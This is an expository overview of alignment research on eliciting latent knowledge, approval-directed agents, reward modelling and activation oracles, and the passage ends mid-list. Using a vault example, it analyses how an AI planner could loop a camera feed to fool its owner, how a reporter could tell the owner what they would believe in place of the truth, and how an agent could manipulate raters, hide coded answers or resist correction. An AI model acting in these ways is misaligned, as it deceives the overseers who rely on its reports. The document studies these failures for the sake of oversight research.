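The designer had said that a concept like autonomy was mainly a problem for systems that rely on internal representations, since a good predictor of human behaviour would learn it anyway. When questioned, the designer conceded that this was confused, because a system that had failed to learn the concept would also make bad predictions about what people want. The designer still wanted some reason to expect that the system could represent autonomy at all. The critic thought ordinary behaviour provided enough evidence, because people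 regularly turn down offers that would take away their control.

This concession helps the case for asking, because designers can detect a missing concept from wrong answers without finding it in the network. But it also means that asking doesn't avoid the difficulty. The critic was also pessimistic about predicting preferences in new situations without examples from them. By the end, the designer was leaning towards plans that look good in the person's ontology but also take account of the AI's different predictions, without using the AI's internal representation, which is roughly what a planner that asks questions does.

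An AI that is unsure how to apply its goal to a new model could ask its programmers, but Arbital warns that this may bring the problem back, because the AI's goals must then include a definition of "programmer". If that definition mentions carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the AI may not know where to find its programmers in the model. Designers could instead define the programmers by what arrives through a particular webcam, but then the AI may not recognise them through a new one. A more general definition has to identify them within the model.

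A commenter objected that the leading indirect proposals define behaviour in terms of what the system perceives, and don't require locating a programmer in its ontology. As with the word "diamond", the system could update what "programmer" refers to as its model changes. But Christiano acknowledges in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* that defining "the user" is closely related to ontology identification. He thinks the problem is one of understanding how learning works, particularly language learning, and that goal-directed agents need to solve it too.

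Approval still reduces the number of things a designer must define. For a utility function, the designer has to identify diamonds, persons, autonomy and everything else of value. For an approval-directed agent, the designer has to identify only an overseer and what it means for the overseer to reflect, but every decision then depends on those two definitions.

### How the overseer should rate risks

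Even with a perfect definition of the overseer, the agent may behave badly if the overseer uses the scale badly. Christiano describes an agent that is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge will collapse with probability 1%, but it also thinks the overseer knows for certain whether it will. Suppose the overseer always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0. The table compares this with a graded scale, whose numbers are invented:

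| Scale | Action | Rating if the bridge would hold (0.99) | Rating if it would collapse (0.01) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only | Take a detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Graded | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Graded | Take a detour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

On the first scale, the agent crosses because it maximises the probability of choosing the best action, and that scale penalises a fatal mistake no more than a slight delay. On the graded scale, it takes the detour because the penalty is only 0.001 for the delay but 1 for a collapse.

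The graded scale works only if its proportions are right, because the ratings are utilities and the planner averages them. The agent takes the detour as long as its rating is above 0.99, so if the overseer lowers the rating to 0.98 for wasting time, the agent crosses instead. With questions, the overseer no longer has to write the utilities in the model's terms, but still has to decide how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

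The overseer can instead rate each action by what the agent knew at the time. The detour then gets 1, and crossing gets 1 only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. Christiano suggests using both methods and points out that this is easier if the overseer understands what the agent is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

### What the overseer needs to know

The bridge's overseer knows more than the agent, which does no harm once the ratings are in proportion, but an overseer who knows less than the agent is a problem. Christiano gives the example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer might discover which one after long reflection, but to get the agent to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the agent knows.

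Probability theory supports this. Let D be the event that the diamond is in box A. If the overseer has all the agent's evidence and perhaps more, and both reason correctly from the same starting beliefs, then

E[P(D | overseer's evidence) | agent's evidence] = P(D | agent's evidence)

If the agent gives box A a probability of 0.8, it expects the overseer's probability to average 0.8, even if the overseer will look inside and give it a probability of 1 or 0.

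The formula fails when the overseer lacks some of the agent's evidence. Suppose the vault's owner rates each action by the probability that the diamond is there:

| What the owner knows | Expected rating for guarding | Expected rating for looping |
|---|---|---|
| Only the picture, which the owner trusts | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The picture and what the agent did | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Where the diamond is | 0.7 | 0.2 |

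To rank the two actions correctly, the owner has to know that one of them replaces the video, but not where the diamond is. An agent that makes this decision using thousands of facts about wiring and shift patterns would have to convey the relevant ones to the owner. Christiano considers it a key open question whether AI assistants can help people understand everything such a system "understands".

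### Decisions limited by the overseer

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it expects its overseer to rate that action highly. Christiano describes the quality of its decisions as limited by the agent's ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower. In chess, such an agent makes the moves its overseer thinks are good. It won't play a winning sacrifice that the overseer would still consider a blunder after hours of study, but a goal-directed agent would.

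Because the overseer's deliberation is hypothetical, it can include computers, assistants and far more time than any real decision would allow, which raises this limit. The overseer can also raise it by rating smaller steps, such as which positions the chess program should examine next, rather than the move itself. Many sensible small choices may add up to a player much stronger than the overseer.

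Christiano's main reply is bootstrapping. In Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, he proposes that a person and an existing approval-directed agent judge a new agent's actions together. The new agent can be more capable than the person as long as the pair can evaluate it, and it can then help evaluate its successor. In a later post on Arbital, he suggests that it may be fine for people to take days to evaluate a decision the AI makes in seconds. The process depends on each team being able to judge the next agent, and a mistake at one stage could affect later ones.

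*Learn policies or goals?* also considers the objection that goals are easier to learn than approval, because a goal and a world model often describe good behaviour compactly, and data about cause and effect are easier to get than ratings of individual decisions. Christiano replies that an approval-directed agent can use those data too. It could infer what people want with inverse reinforcement learning, then predict that they will approve of actions that help them get it. A few ratings would be enough to confirm this pattern. The agent could also depart from the inferred goal when it predicted that people would object to the results, whereas an agent whose final goal is the inferred utility function would have no reason to.

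### Actions that only look good

Approval-directed agents still search for the highest-rated action, so they may find one that is rated highly only because the overseer, or the system predicting the overseer, has made a mistake.

Christiano expects many mistakes with an approval-directed agent to be mild. He expects an apathetic overseer who judges actions superficially to produce a lackadaisical agent, which people would soon notice. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. An approval-directed agent would let people switch it off if it predicted that the overseer wanted this, even if it believed it could be more useful by staying on. It would also need very little understanding of people to predict that they would disapprove of having their brains taken apart to learn their preferences.

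Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this optimism. As Christiano describes the objection, a system predicting what a person would approve of might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get their utility function slightly wrong. It might then predict that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction, and that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard it would be for the system to notice that it was bad or at least uncertain.

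In a comment on the same post, Ryan Carey accepts that small errors may be harmless among the kinds of actions people take, but thinks an optimiser will look for extreme actions, where errors can be catastrophic. He mentions an alternative called quantilizing, which chooses at random from the best-rated fraction of a familiar set of actions instead of taking the single best one.

For example, suppose 1 in 100,000 of the actions a person might take is disastrous but gets a perfect predicted rating. An agent that takes the highest-rated action may well choose a disastrous one. An agent that chooses at random from the top 1% takes a disastrous action with probability at most (1/100,000) / (1/100), or 1 in 1,000, but it gives up most of the benefit of finding an unusually good action.

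The procedure for collecting ratings can also cause errors. Suppose developers simulate the overseer, show the simulation a description of every possible sequence of actions, and carry out the one with the highest rating. That sequence might win because its description manipulates the simulated overseer into approving. The actions themselves might have no special effect, because the harm comes from reading the description. Rating one action at a time makes it harder for the search to find a gradual manipulation, but a single description could still mislead the overseer. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that when people supply real ratings, a system may optimise the actions it shows them to distort their judgment. Some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

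Christiano's answer is to apply approval within the agent as well. The agent would choose each step of its own reasoning because the overseer would approve of that step, so it would never search for actions that exploit the overseer's mistakes. One reader thought this only moved the errors down a level instead of removing them. Christiano also said that the most important question to pursue next was probably how to build an intelligent agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

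### Learning the ratings

Reward modelling puts a version of this idea into practice. People compare pairs of outputs or runs, and developers train a model to give higher scores to the ones people prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y))

where r is the learned score and σ is the same function that the linear probe used. If the vault's owner prefers a run that shows a diamond to one that shows an empty pedestal 95% of the time, training pushes the difference between their scores towards ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Developers then train a policy to get high scores, and the reward model takes the place of the person.

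Training a model on human feedback can take little computing power compared with the rest of its training. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, people preferred InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, to a model 100 times larger that hadn't had this training. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training.

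Those ratings were quick, unlike the long deliberations Christiano imagined. At four hours per judgment, 20,000 hours would allow only 5,000 judgments. A reward model trained on quick ratings learns what people think after a brief look, and training a policy against it favors outputs that make a good first impression. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* therefore proposes training assistants to help people evaluate harder tasks, then using the improved evaluations to train the next system, much as in Christiano's bootstrapping.

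Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to correct for evaluators' false beliefs instead of taking their feedback at face value. Their idea is easy to apply to the vault. Let v₁ be the value the owner places on having the diamond, v₀ the value of having lost it, and b the owner's probability that it is there. The owner's rating is then

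rating = b · v₁ + (1 − b) · v₀

The owner trusts the picture, so b is 1 when it shows a diamond and 0 when it shows an empty pedestal. Ratings of 1 and 0 then give v₁ = 1 and v₀ = 0, and a planner whose model includes the recording gives looping a score of 0.2. Suppose instead that the system models the owner as knowing about the recording, so that b is 0.2 on looped runs. Suppose also that it has ratings only for looped runs and for guarded runs that show a diamond. The guarded runs give v₁ = 1, and the looped runs, also rated 1, require 0.2 · v₁ + 0.8 · v₀ = 1. The solution is v₀ = 1, which would mean that the owner values an empty vault as much as one with the diamond in it.

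A correct model of the owner's beliefs isn't always enough. If the owner has only seen pictures of a diamond, b is always 1 and the ratings contain no information about v₀. Lang and Forré characterise when this kind of ambiguity remains, and show that a sufficiently flexible model of the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes replace an exact one. They tentatively suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models to build such a model, so their way of interpreting people's answers may also require reading internal states.

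### Asking for choices and for probabilities of harm

A designer can also learn what an agent predicts by giving it goals and watching what it chooses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that someone can recover this model from the agent's choices alone.

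Suppose an agent can repeat a guarding trial ten times, always starting with the diamond in the vault. Before the first trial, the designer has it choose one of two goals, either that the diamond survives at most k times or that it survives more than k times. If the true probability of survival is 0.7, "at most 6" succeeds with probability 0.35 and "at most 7" with probability 0.62. A competent agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k = 6 and "at most k" when k = 7, which suggests a survival probability of about 0.65. With 100 trials, the switch would come at k = 70 and give a more accurate estimate.

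This works without looking at internal states, but the proof assumes the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover the agent's prediction about a diamond hidden behind a looped video. The agent must also be good at pursuing unusual goals that the designer invents. An agent that considers only the immediate result of its actions needn't have learned a model.

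*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a system that has no goals of its own, called "Scientist AI". One part of it generates theories to explain data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. Developers could use it as a guardrail for a separate agent. Before each action, they would ask it for the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. If harm means losing the diamond, the probability is 0.3 for guarding and 0.8 for looping, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks only the loop.

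Averaging over theories can hide a serious possibility. Suppose a theory with probability 0.6 predicts that an action does harm with probability 0.1, while another with probability 0.4 puts the probability of harm at 0.7. The average is 0.34, and a guardrail that uses it allows the action. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and several of the same colleagues look for bounds based on theories that are cautious but still plausible. If the second theory counts as plausible, a guardrail based on it uses 0.7 and blocks the action. Too much caution would make the agent useless, since almost any action is dangerous under some theory.

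A guardrail has an easier task than a utility function because it only has to rule out bad actions, not rank the good ones. People still have to define harm, and the system still has to apply their definition to unfamiliar plans. If the separate agent can keep submitting plans until one passes, it may find one whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

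## Checking that the answers report what the model knows

An answering system can match every labelled example and still report that a missing diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues devote most of *Eliciting latent knowledge* to this failure. Their "reporter" is the component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. The designers train it only on runs simple enough for a person watching the video to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about runs that nobody can follow.

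### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Let z be the predictor's internal state, φ the map from the predictor's ontology to the owner's, o the predicted video and a the plan. Given a question q, a direct translator computes

answer(q, φ(z))

while a human simulator computes

answer(q, P_owner(· | o, a))

where P_owner(· | o, a) is what the owner would believe after seeing the video and the plan. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while the owner thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator looks through the points for the diamond and converts its position into one of the owner's three options. The simulator ignores the points and works out which option the owner would choose after watching the video.

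In the vault, the owner sees the plan only as a long list of commands and can't tell that some of them replace the video. Both reporters give guarding an average of 0.7. The translator gives looping 0.2 and the simulator gives it 1.0, so a planner that relies on the simulator loops the video, as it did when it scored the picture.

Labels from runs with an accurate camera can't separate the two reporters, and mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If the owner mislabels 3 runs out of 1,000 because a reflection looked like a diamond, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 997. Christiano and colleagues expect labelling mistakes to be the easier part of the problem. Designers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and train an AI critic to point out how that person might be wrong. In the rest of their analysis,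 Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels and consider which reporter training would produce.

They count only clear failures, without formally defining "knowledge". A failure is clear if the question is about something concrete, some feature of the predictor's calculation tracks the answer and improves its predictions, and the reporter still answers wrongly. The merged vault model described earlier has no such feature, so a wrong answer from it wouldn't count.

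Christiano and colleagues' method is a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other looks for a plausible predictor that would make it fail. One such case is enough to reject the proposal, because they worry that training that works on today's systems could fail on more capable ones too quickly for anyone to replace it. In most of their cases, both the predictor and the owner reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on certain others. Real predictors are messier, but they doubt that this would make honest reporters easier to train.

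### Richer training data

The designers could have a trusted person operate the vault and label the runs, since an operator who plans a trick knows what they did. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would answer wrongly, and training would penalise it. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100. This reporter would match every label and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

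AI assistants could teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest and capable, and object only to the resources this would take. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its errors, may find a good predictor with far fewer resources than assistants would need to explain what it found. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that also has to explain why each protein folds as it does. A developer with only slightly more resources than the predictor requires might have to rely on labels from people who still understand less than the predictor represents.

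People could instead adopt the best predictive model themselves. Imitative generalisation, a speculative method, searches for the change to people's beliefs that would let them predict most accurately. However, the best model may have no variables for diamonds or robbers, and people who reasoned with it could label only the pictures. They would first have to find what in the model corresponds to a diamond, which is the ontology identification problem again.

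### Penalties on the reporter

If both reporters can match any labels people provide, the designers have to look at how each one computes its answers. They could penalise complexity, because a simulator must contain a whole model of the owner's beliefs, while a translator needs only a definition of each of the owner's concepts in the predictor's terms. But the translator gets longer as the predictor grows, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator. Suppose the model of the owner takes 1 million bits to write, and translation takes 20 bits for each relevant variable in the predictor. The penalty would then favour the simulator once the predictor had more than 50,000 relevant variables.

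Penalising computation time looks more promising, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already calculated about the diamond, while a simulator has to infer the owner's beliefs from the video. But the simulator is slow only if the training questions require hard inferences, and some of the hardest, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, would be beyond both reporters. If the inferences are easy, the simulator takes about the same time however large the predictor is, while the translator may have to read more variables as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of questions would make this penalty work.

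The simulator also depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Designers could penalize a reporter for both its own computation and all the computation needed to produce the values it reads. Suppose a robber puts a picture of the room in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 5, and the picture tears at minute 30. A translator can answer once the predictor has calculated the first five minutes, but a simulator needs all thirty because the tear changes what the owner believes.

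A more careful robber could reverse this order by rigging the camera perfectly at minute 5 and taking the diamond at minute 30:

| Robbery | What happens to the diamond is settled | What the owner will believe is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Picture that later tears | minute 5 | minute 30 |
| Camera rigged in advance | minute 30 | minute 5 |

A reporter could save time by answering "yes, it's there" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that the owner will believe it has stayed. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty favours it. In the second robbery, the shortcut produces a false "yes" at minute 5.

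Designers could also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalise a simulator, which works with any predictor that represents video in the same way, but not a translator, which works with only one predictor because it relies on what particular variables mean. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. The check needs little extra code if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a simulation of a few physical laws.

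Designers could also look for inconsistencies between runs. If two runs are almost identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that run is suspicious. A reporter might still find a set of false answers that passes every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues think this argument is far from conclusive, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

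### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because if two runs produce the same video but the diamond is gone in one of them, only a translator's answers would differ. But a simulator could also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations the owner would consider possible.

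Others proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example to reconstruct the predictor's state. A reporter could then hide a code in answers that no observation would contradict, such as answers about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Entrants responded by restricting the form of the answers and requiring them to be consistent. This makes hiding a code harder, but when tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter could still use its answer about tampering as part of a code.

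Sam Marks suggested penalising sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of robberies, the screen goes up in front of the camera twice as fast each time, until it goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing. A translator's answers barely change from one robbery to the next, while a simulator switches from "gone" to "there" at the first robbery that leaves no trace. However, it is hard to define a small change in the world using the predictor's state. If the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes what it describes.

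Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to edit the predictor. The designers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changed the reporter's answer from "there" to "gone", run the rest of the calculation, and see whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by describing an imaginary robbery whenever one particular value was edited.

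Several entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough for translation to be the easiest option, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine-learning researchers similarly expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest, because small updates are enough to keep it so. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, quite different way of predicting. It might start by modelling every cell in a grid and later learn to track the shapes that move across it. The translator would then need a whole new part, and a simulator might be easier to add.

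These counterexamples generally assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating. The game doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely this is, and playing it can't show whether the assumption is true, because that depends on how real predictors represent the world. In the Othello experiments described earlier, a single rotation was enough to translate between two versions of Othello inside one network, so translation may sometimes be simple.

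### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues require a reporter to answer only questions that already make sense to the person asking, and whose answers are clear to anyone who understands what happened. The reporter doesn't have to explain unfamiliar concepts or settle borderline cases such as carbon-14 diamonds. They call this narrow elicitation.

The important questions are about why things look normal. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If nobody touched it, "it's the same chair" is the right answer, even if the predictor represents only constantly changing physical fields. That answer is wrong if someone replaced the chair with a carefully chosen copy, even by an unfamiliar method.

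This can work for mistaken concepts too. Suppose people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. When ten guests fall ill at a party, "there was miasma" is an acceptable answer because something real is causing the pattern that people use the word to explain. The same answer would not be acceptable if someone had poisoned the guests.

Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain affect what he says. Narrow elicitation would catch a machine that replaced part of his memory, but not one that only influences choices people already regard as random. If he says "7" when someone asks for a random number, the reporter may attribute it to chance, because people expect no better explanation. But if he says that Paris is the capital of France, and a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers this, the reporter mustn't say that he learned it at school.

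### From factual answers to a utility function

Nobody could judge the distant future by asking only questions like these. An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore proposes that people judge only the near future and delegate the rest. The vault's owner would compare the people they could become by tomorrow under different plans. They would ask whether each of these people had eaten, whether anyone had hurt them, and whether the person on camera was real. The owner would choose a favourite, H₁, to decide what happens next. H₁ would choose H₂ in the same way, and so on:

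Hₙ₊₁ = the candidate that Hₙ rates highest

The AI would predict these choices. After many steps, it would take the action it predicted the last person in the chain would like best.

The first people in the chain only have to judge whether someone is safe and in good condition to make decisions. Later people have had longer to work out what a good future would be, so today's designers don't have to define it. Until they decided, the AI would only have to keep people safe and preserve their options and resources, without predicting their conclusions in detail. The proposal assumes that keeping people safe is fairly easy, and that they can accept an AI that mostly does the basics while they think.

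Small errors could add up. If each day's choice had a 0.1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, a ten-year chain of choices would have about a 2.6% chance (0.999³⁶⁵⁰) of avoiding such an error. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already depend on such a chain, because what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. This reply is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but less so for deliberate manipulation. A skilled marketer might show the owner an ad that leads them, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips, even though nothing looks wrong on any single day.

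Narrow elicitation can't detect this, so the appendix proposes averaging over all the ads the owner might equally well have seen. Suppose there are 1,000 such ads, and only one leads the owner to rate a future full of paperclips at 1 instead of 0. The average rating is 0.001, so the AI has almost no reason to pursue that future. But the AI would have to predict what would have happened if events had gone differently, which may require more than honest answers about the expected future. Averaging also goes wrong when normal conditions are rare among the possible ones. For example, most possible atmospheres might slowly drive people mad, and the average would then mostly reflect the opinions of people who had gone mad.

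So honest factual answers could replace a definition of everything valuable, provided the AI can also make these other predictions. The appendix only sketches the scheme and leaves several parts open, including how to combine choices when the future is uncertain.

### Can labelled facts be enough?

One argument suggests that no automatic method could reliably extend a person's concepts from a limited set of labels. It assumes that such a method exists. Given an easy set of labelled cases, E₀, the method never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it always answers "yes" correctly in at least one case outside E₀. Its users can add that case to their labels, giving a larger set E₁, and train another predictor and reporter. As long as they keep finding suitable predictors, the process can't stop until it covers every case.

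Some of those cases depend on what people value. Suppose an operation turned a dog into its own mirror image. Its organs would look normal, but it would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. Whether the change matters depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, but the labels contain only factual answers. To stop before reaching such cases, a method would also need information about what people value. The argument's proponents therefore suspect that no method can have both guarantees, but they haven't proved it.

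One critic pointed out that the process could go on forever without making much progress. Suppose the task is to recognise Hungarian essays about astrology, and the easy set contains only essays below a certain length. Each round might add only essays that become easy once one more space is removed from the end. The method would always satisfy the second guarantee but learn nothing about other long essays.

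Other critics objected that a method can't gain information by treating its own guesses as labels. If each of 100 rounds independently had a 99% chance of being error-free, there would be only a 37% chance that all 100 were. The proponents suggested improving the odds by requiring agreement between reporters trained on different sensors, such as cameras and microphones. A critic replied that agreement might add nothing, because the reporters could make the same mistakes.

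Another objection was that the argument first excludes cases without clear answers, then relies on them. As with carbon-14, a reporter could leave those cases undecided and the planner could avoid them.

The argument is therefore strongest against a perfect guarantee. It doesn't rule out a reporter that is usually right when there is a clear answer and otherwise declines to answer. But the dog example suggests that declining in the right cases may require some knowledge of people's values.

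Asking the model questions therefore brings back much of the original problem, because an honest reporter needs the same φ as a utility function written in the owner's terms does. But designers can train a reporter to find φ instead of writing it themselves, and can test its answers against facts they kept out of its training. This helps only where somebody knows the truth. Experimenters can create such a case by giving a language model a secret and checking whether a reporter finds it.

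### Questioning a language model's internal states

In 2024 researchers introduced LatentQA, the task of answering ordinary-language questions about a language model's internal states, or activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers train to answer questions about the original's activations. They put placeholders in the question and add one activation to the oracle's own internal state at each of them:

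hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here vᵢ is the activation from the original model, hᵢ is the oracle's state at the placeholder, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales vᵢ to the same length as hᵢ. The roughly 1 million training examples included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words before or after the ones the activations came from.

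The team tested the oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which were trained to use a secret without revealing it. Twenty of them give hints about a secret word without saying it. Others tailor their answers to the user's gender while denying that they know it, or follow coded instructions without mentioning them. The oracles had never been given activations from models with this kind of extra training.

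| Secret | Oracle | Best earlier method using internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
| Coded instructions | 59% | 52% |

The oracles also beat the earlier methods at identifying the user's gender. But researchers can sometimes do as well without looking inside the model. The best such method had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on only two of the three tasks. They also missed the secret word about four times in five, so these tests show that a reporter can find hidden information, but not that anyone could rely on it.

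### Answers from reconstructed text

An activation oracle can also answer correctly without reporting what the model knows. It may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion. A human simulator does much the same with the predicted video. In either case, the answers are good as long as the text or video contains the truth.

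Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle questions about the model's activations. The oracle couldn't find the answer by reconstructing the text, because the text didn't contain it. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with about 5% for an oracle without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The low scores may be partly because the open models' activations didn't represent the facts reliably. When asked directly, these models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

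*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports tests of publicly released oracles on less familiar problems. Their answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. Text inversion explained many of the apparent successes. Because an oracle is itself a capable language model, it could also sometimes answer without using the activations.

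In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale adjusted for guessing. The team still calls the gains in capability marginal and says the oracles often make things up. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat a linear probe.

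Some earlier results looked worse than they were because of how researchers scored them. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as chance, because it usually answered "no". When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", its AUROC was 0.83. The oracle could rank examples fairly well, but a planner that used only its yes-or-no answers would have done no better than guessing.

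### Knowing when an answer is wrong

As with probes, a planner needs probabilities that it can safely average. Oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they often answer even when their confidence is low. Asking oracles to state their confidence may not help, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that a signal of uncertainty in the activations wasn't reflected in the confidence they wrote.

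Repeating the question works better. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions had an answer that was kept. This would help someone who can wait or check in another way. But it wouldn't expose a human simulator, because a simulator could give the same wrong answer all ten times.

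*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a failure closer to the one Christiano and colleagues feared. Fine-tuning an oracle can leave it unable to report one concept. An ordinary oracle could still find the concept in the same activations, and a linear probe could still find it inside the fine-tuned oracle, so the information had reached the oracle. Its later layers didn't turn that information into the right word, and disabling some of them restored the right answers. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answers, and the researchers could tell they were wrong because they already knew which concept to look for.

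In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the original plan of training on easy questions and hoping for correct answers to hard ones. They compared it with methods that use no labels, combinations of the two, and groups of models, using datasets they built around three difficulties they expect in realistic use. Some combinations and groups did better than the other methods, but none did well reliably on all three difficulties.

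### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and an overseer can read it without access to internal states. But the model also learned to produce this reasoning, which may leave out what led to the answer. If the vault's controller wrote "I'll secure the room and keep the camera running", the owner would have to check this like any other answer.

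*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses activation oracles to look for one such omission, where a model represents that it is being tested but doesn't write this down. The researchers take activations from three depths in the network and ask the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They also ask with the two options reversed, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last. They compare the probabilities the oracle gives to the two answers.

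Bauer and colleagues found that reading a model's reasoning often gives the same insight as questioning its activations. They expect oracles to be more useful when a model does much of its calculation without writing it down. In one test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle given only the last activation averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness, while one given the last 50 averaged 2.10. The second score was still less than half the maximum, but it was higher than the model's own score when it was given the full text and asked the same question.

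## Asking a language model what it prefers

Christiano and colleagues restricted their reporter to questions about the outside world. A designer can also ask a language model which of two outcomes it would prefer. If the model will act on its own, its preferences may indicate what it would try to bring about. Its preferences may also be an easy way to estimate what people want, since it learned from an enormous amount of human writing. For either purpose, researchers can fit a utility function to the model's choices.

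### Fitting a utility function to choices

The researchers first write a list of outcomes in words. They show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with one letter. This is a forced choice, because the model can't answer that the two are equal. They ask the same question many times because a language model's replies are partly random, and they swap the two outcomes half the time because many models favour a particular letter. For each pair, this gives a choice rate, such as 0.84 for the first outcome over the second.

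A random-utility model turns these rates into utilities. It assumes that the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. In Thurstone's version, the utility of outcome A follows a bell curve with mean μ_A and variance var_A, independently of the other outcomes. The choice rate is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(var_A + var_B))

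where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted rates are as close as possible to the observed ones.

Suppose a language model controls the vault, and its owner asks about three outcomes:

- **A:** the diamond is there and the camera is accurate.
- **B:** the diamond is there and the video is looped.
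- **C:** the diamond is gone and the video is looped.

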